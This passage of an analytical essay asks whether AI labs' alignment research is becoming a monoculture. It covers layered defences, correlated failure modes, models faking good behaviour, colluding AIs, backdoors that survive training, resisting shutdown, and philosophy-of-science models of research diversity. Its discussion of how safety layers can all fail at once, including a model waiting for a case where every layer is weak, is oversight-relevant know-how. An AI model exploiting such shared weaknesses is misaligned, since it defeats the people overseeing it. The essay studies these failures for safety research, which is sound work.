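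Labs will have strong reasons to use such agents whatever the effect on diversity. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven faults where there was a human idea to compare. This performance comparison favors the agents, because they could test and improve their methods and the people couldn't.

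Automation may also change which problems get attention. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests because an agent needs a score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check. On those tasks, agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A careful lab might therefore automate the measurable work first. If labs do this, their output on faults with standard tests should rise much faster than their output on harder subjects, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisors.

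### What keeps the labs apart

Competing labs have a reason to keep commercially useful discoveries secret. If one lab keeps a better training method to itself, the others will continue using their own. Secrecy should preserve differences mostly in commercially valuable research, while methods in subjects such as interpretability should spread more easily.

RLHF is an obvious counterexample, since it is very useful and every lab uses it. But researchers published it in 2017, years before ChatGPT showed how useful it was. Methods that the labs developed after ChatGPT would be a fairer test. Even if a lab keeps such a method secret, it may not stay in that lab for long, because staff change employers.

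The views of founders and senior researchers also matter. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's large share of the interpretability papers may reflect its values and history, because they found only weak or indirect commercial reasons for the work. Reducing large-scale risks was an important aim of all three companies when they began, though they may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow.

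Departures could show how much a lab's research depends on individuals. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, demand for chatbots was growing at all three labs, so the market alone doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up its main alignment programme. The team's leaders left at about the same time, but it is hard to tell whether the programme ended because they left or they left because the company had stopped supporting it.

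Other organisations are trying to widen the field from outside the labs. Resolution, Irving's nonprofit, brings together people from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years, according to Anthropic co-founder Clark in *Import AI 461*. That would be roughly a tenth to a fifth the size of the three labs' safety teams. Clark welcomed Resolution, partly because its independence would let it raise the alarm if a lab did something dangerous.

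Resolution plans to work on several kinds of theory at once and combine them to predict when a method will fail. For example, game theory might show what two debating AIs would end up doing, while learning theory might show which parts of training to adjust so that they end up honest. Some of this overlaps with Google DeepMind's work on debate.

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, departs further from the labs' approach. It wants to build an AI that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own, whereas the labs are building agents that act. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to another alternative, AI systems with mathematical proofs that their risk stays below a set level. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect this kind of research because it is slow and does little for current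 products. The UK AI Security Institute's grants to 60 alignment projects also support people outside the labs.

These efforts make the whole field more diverse, but they may not change the labs. A lab could even drop a subject because it knew somebody else was funded to study it. Delaney and colleagues wrote their study partly to help funders avoid duplicating what companies do, and if funders follow that advice, the labs and the outsiders will divide the work. A count of the labs' papers would then show a narrower range of subjects even if the field had lost nothing.

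The labs sometimes adopt outside ideas. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, introduced AI control as a research programme in 2023, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind later took it up. Adopting it broadened each lab's research but also made the two labs more alike.

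## Would a monoculture be dangerous?

The main argument that a monoculture would be dangerous has four premises:

1. Safety will rest on several layers of protection, because no single technique is reliable enough.
2. Extra layers add little protection if they fail in the same cases.
3. Techniques with the same assumptions tend to fail in the same cases.
4. Narrower research leaves the labs with more techniques that share assumptions.

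If all four are true, narrowing raises the chance that every layer fails at once.

### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers call layered protection "defence in depth" and often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

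Dung and Mai argue that even a mathematical proof that a system is safe would not remove the need for other techniques, because the proof could use too narrow a definition of safety and fallible people would still write the code. They also cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of training, including RLHF, failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on any one of the three, but it also shows that a whole set of techniques can fail.

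If layer i misses a dangerous case with probability mᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the chance that all n layers miss it is

P = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Ten independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion. A single technique that failed one time in a hundred would be far less reliable. But if the ten layers always failed in the same cases, they would all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would be useless. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the same rule to computer security, objects that everyone recommends layers without saying how much a layer helps.

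Real layers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that a shared cause defeats every layer one time in a hundred, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. Then

P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ,

where c is the chance of the shared cause, here 0.01, and q is the chance that a layer fails for reasons of its own. If each layer still fails one time in ten overall, q is about 0.09.

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
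|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

With the shared cause, layers beyond the third add almost no protection. But one more layer that the shared cause didn't affect would cut the risk to about 1 in 1,000, even if that layer failed one time in ten for other reasons. If it failed half the time, it would still halve the risk. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses.

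Overlapping layers can still be worth having, since the second layer in the table cuts the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 55. Independence is a matter of degree, and the premise is about how much protection a lab loses without it, which can be a lot in practice. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites findings that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently, and that language models from different companies make correlated errors. The formulas also treat dangerous cases as random, but a model trying to cause harm could wait for a case in which every layer was weak. Even a small overlap between the layers' weaknesses would then matter a great deal.

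Methods can share an assumption and still fail on different answers. RLHF and Constitutional AI both assume that a grader can recognise a bad answer, but a tired person and an AI grader may overlook different ones. For known faults, researchers can measure the overlap. If two filters each miss 10% of a set of jailbreaks and their misses are independent, about 1% should get past both. If 6% get past both, the filters share a weakness, whatever their designers assumed. Nobody can run this test on deception that only a much more capable model could manage, so researchers have to reason about it from assumptions.

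The weakest premise is that narrower research produces more techniques with shared assumptions. A lab could drop half its topics and keep an input filter, a probe and a limit on the model's access, which would probably fail for different reasons. Another lab could study ten topics that all depend on models reasoning honestly in words. Still, nobody knows in advance which assumption will prove false, so a lab that has explored methods with many different assumptions is more likely to have one that still works.

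Such a method could be useful even if the lab had never added it to the stack. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, a lab could switch to a training method that made resistance less likely, but only if somebody had already developed one. Klinger and colleagues give an example from nuclear power, where early military demand locked the industry into a type of reactor less suitable for civilian use.

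### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined which alignment techniques share failure modes, and they knew of no earlier study of the question. They define a failure mode as a situation in which a technique has a real chance of not keeping people safe. They looked for conditions that could affect many techniques and left out those specific to one, such as lies being easier to defend than the truth in a debate.

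Their seven techniques are RLHF, feedback from an AI (as in Constitutional AI), weak-to-strong generalisation, debate, iterated amplification, "Scientist AI" and representation engineering. Scientist AI is Bengio's proposal for an AI without goals of its own. In representation engineering, researchers show a model examples of a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of internal activity that goes with it, and strengthen that pattern.

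In the table, "yes" means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
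| Models fake good behaviour from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training for good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
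| Number of clear weaknesses | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses. RLHF differs only on collusion, because people give the feedback and the model has no AI grader to collude with. These three techniques are also the closest to the labs' usual practice. All three labs use RLHF, Anthropic trains Claude with AI feedback, and OpenAI developed weak-to-strong generalisation, which Anthropic's 2025 recommendations also include. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to how the labs build models. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, and the lab then adjusts its behaviour. All three techniques are part of that adjustment and need someone or something to judge the results.

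A lab that relied on these three techniques alone would have no protection under five of the seven conditions. Adding representation engineering would leave two, early faking and dangerous generalisation. Adding debate as well would leave only dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more work on combining debate with representation engineering, although they say it is an open question whether debate works in practice.

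Some of the table's entries are doubtful. Amplification is listed as not prone to early faking or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both, because AIs working on separate parts of a task could deceive people or conspire. Adding those two would give amplification four weaknesses. Extreme capability is also described in the text as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but marked as unclear in the table.

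The table marks debate "no" for early faking because of proofs that honest debaters can win under idealised conditions. But models that had faked good behaviour since early in training might well collude too, and debate is vulnerable to collusion. The table treats conditions such as early faking and collusion separately, so it can't show what happens when one makes another more likely.

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and say that neither list is exhaustive. A "yes" means only that failure is a real possibility, so two techniques with a "yes" in the same row wouldn't necessarily fail on the same case, and the entries can't be used in the formulas above. Dung and Mai also left out safety tests, monitoring and AI control, which they consider promising because these work so differently. The labs have been adding those layers, so the table is evidence of overlap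 between training methods but doesn't show how much the labs' whole defences overlap.

The techniques with the most unusual weaknesses may also be the hardest to add. Labs can apply representation engineering to a model they have already trained, but debate and amplification assume that a model learns its skills and its good behaviour in the same process, which isn't how labs train models now. Scientist AI would need a new kind of training. If labs want these options later, somebody has to develop them long before they are needed.

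### How many approaches to pursue

Variety is also useful when nobody knows which approach will work. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess with the help of toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so every chemist uses them, and "they are still working on the problem". Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better to split between the two methods.

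Kitcher calculates the best division. In one version, n people working on a method succeed with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance that the method works with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly it responds to more people. The first few people on a method add the most. If there are N people in all, and only one of the two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the more promising one is

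n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

For example, suppose ten chemists have one method with a 60% chance of working and another with a 30% chance, and k is 0.2. The formula gives 6.7, so about seven should use the better method and three the worse one. Their chance of success is then 59%, compared with 52% if all ten use the better method.

The answer changes if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. Kitcher finds that if even the whole group is too small to exhaust the better method, everyone should work on it. *The simple economics of research portfolios* similarly concludes that society should usually fund several projects on a problem, but that a single project can be best if returns grow with its size. The paper also points out that similar projects have highly correlated risks. Three labs that all try the same method are therefore likely to succeed or fail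 together.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that science's system of credit can give researchers a reason to choose the less promising method. The first person to make a discovery gets the prestige, and others who were close get little. In the example, if all ten chemists use the better method and are equally likely to get the credit, each has about a 5.2% chance of getting it. A chemist who switched would have a 5.4% chance. So one chemist has a selfish reason to switch, but a second wouldn't follow, and the best division requires three to switch.

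Philosophers still argue about these models. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon object that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the results. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's own model gives no good reason to divide research labour. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, points out that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from checking whether a discovery is real.

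A more basic difficulty for alignment is that nobody knows p or k for any method, so although the models show when dividing the field would help, they can't be used to work out how many people should work on agent foundations. Credit for being first may also spread researchers out less at a company, where a manager can assign everyone to the method that suits the next product. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model in which researchers favour the dominant technology even when society would benefit from preserving an alternative. An organisation that preserves the alternative funds the work itself but shares the benefit with everyone else.

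### Giving up on a method too soon

Even a field that starts with several approaches may drop the right one after some bad luck. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used models in 2007 and 2010 to study how this risk depends on the way researchers share results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the models with the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

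The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors think it could be slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she currently prefers, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. Because the difference is so small, the new drug looks worse than the old one in about 46% of these 1,000-patient batches. If everyone sees the same unlucky batches, they may all abandon the new drug for good, like the gamblers in Hedden and Raghavan's example who share one record.

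Zollman compared groups in which every doctor shares results with all the others to groups in which the doctors form a ring and each shares only with her two neighbours. The rings were slower to settle on a drug but more likely to choose the better one, because a doctor's unlucky results took longer to spread. Making doctors stubborn about their first opinions had a similar effect. But when doctors were both isolated and stubborn, they often failed to agree at all. Zollman concluded that a field needs diversity for a while and should then give it up.

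Rosenstock and colleagues ran the models under many more conditions and found that isolation helped only on hard problems. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and there was no advantage when the drug worked 52.5% of the time. Isolation also helped larger groups less. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the ring succeeded 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

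They suggest better ways to avoid giving up too soon, such as having some people keep testing the less popular option, or demanding more data before anyone draws a conclusion. These methods don't hide good evidence. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods that help groups solve problems work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer. However, Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that such methods can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

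Zollman's main historical example is stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused them. In 1954 a well-known specialist, Eddy Palmer, published a study of more than 1,000 people and reported no bacteria in their stomachs, but he had used a stain that doesn't show bacteria well. In the usual version of the story, everyone believed him and dropped the idea until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall proved him wrong in the 1980s.

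For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched English-language medical papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found hardly any active research on the bacterial theory. This suggests that Palmer's study didn't cause the research to stop. They add that wide communication also helps people find errors, and that other historical examples of Zollman's effect may be hard to find. Their search covered only one database and one language, so it doesn't settle when or why the theory declined.

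Their account of the decline may be more relevant to alignment than the usual story. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't repeat their results. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced stomach acid worked fairly well, including an operation that remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Doctors who could already help their patients had little reason to return to a theory that had failed before. RLHF could have a similar effect if it controls the visible faults of today's models well enough that few people look for a deeper cause.

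Alignment researchers face both easy and hard versions of the doctors' problem. Data on flattery and ordinary jailbreaks are plentiful and easy to collect, so the labs should gain from sharing everything they find. It is far harder to learn from today's experiments whether a method will work on a much more capable model, and only a few hundred people at the labs work on safety, so a few disappointing results could end a promising line of work on that question. The most fitting remedy is to pay some people to continue with unpopular methods. The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues suggests that this would be needed more if an AI adviser steered every team in the same direction.

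### The case for agreement

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that agreement makes detailed scientific progress possible. Scientists who accept the same basic theory and methods don't have to defend them in every paper, so they can do what he called "normal science", which The Irish Times' *Digesting the history of stomach ulcers and how science makes progress* (2022) describes as day-to-day research that fills gaps in understanding. Agreement also gives scientists precise expectations, which make it easier to recognise a result that doesn't fit. Enough of these anomalies can lead them to replace the theory.

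Alignment researchers' shared interest in RLHF has had some of these benefits. Many of them have studied it, so they know a lot about how it fails, including its tendency to produce flattery. If each lab had worked on a private method instead, the field might know less about each one.

But Kuhn's process depends on anomalies appearing in time for scientists to respond. An astronomer whose theory mispredicts a planet's position can try another theory, but a lab may not get another try if its methods first fail on a model capable of enormous damage. So agreement is safer when faults show up early and do limited harm. Kuhn also saw the value of disagreement, and Kitcher credits him with raising the problem of how a field maintains rival theories.

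Replication is another reason to want several labs working on the same thing. A result that is found at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind is more convincing than two unrelated results that nobody has repeated. But labs can share a method without anyone checking it. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent replication, so the field may be facing the risks of similarity without getting much of this benefit.

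Variety has greater drawbacks when researchers are scarce. Spreading a few hundred people over dozens of ideas could leave each idea with too few to make progress, as in Kitcher's case of the critical mass. It could also draw people away from safeguards that current models need. But a small team may be enough to find out whether a neglected idea deserves more people. This suggests keeping small teams on several unusual approaches while most researchers work on the strongest ones.

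Uniformity between labs can reduce the chance that at least one of them has a disaster. If each of three labs has a 1% chance of a disaster and their flaws are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3%, and the chance of a disaster at all three is one in a million. If the labs share every flaw, both chances are 1%. Identical labs are therefore safer if a single disaster would be irreversible, provided that the shared methods are as reliable as the separate ones, but different labs are safer if the world could survive one disaster and learn from it. In either case, each lab needs layers of defence that fail for different reasons, so three labs with the same varied defences could be safer than three labs that each rely on a different single method.

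Universities, nonprofits and governments can also add variety by supporting work that a company would find too slow or too expensive. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects may be better placed to pursue Scientist AI, because they don't have to keep up with commercial rivals. Labs sometimes adopt outside ideas, as they did with AI control. But a technique protects people from a lab's model only if the lab uses it, and a lab in a hurry may not have time to adapt a method that outsiders developed for a different kind of system.
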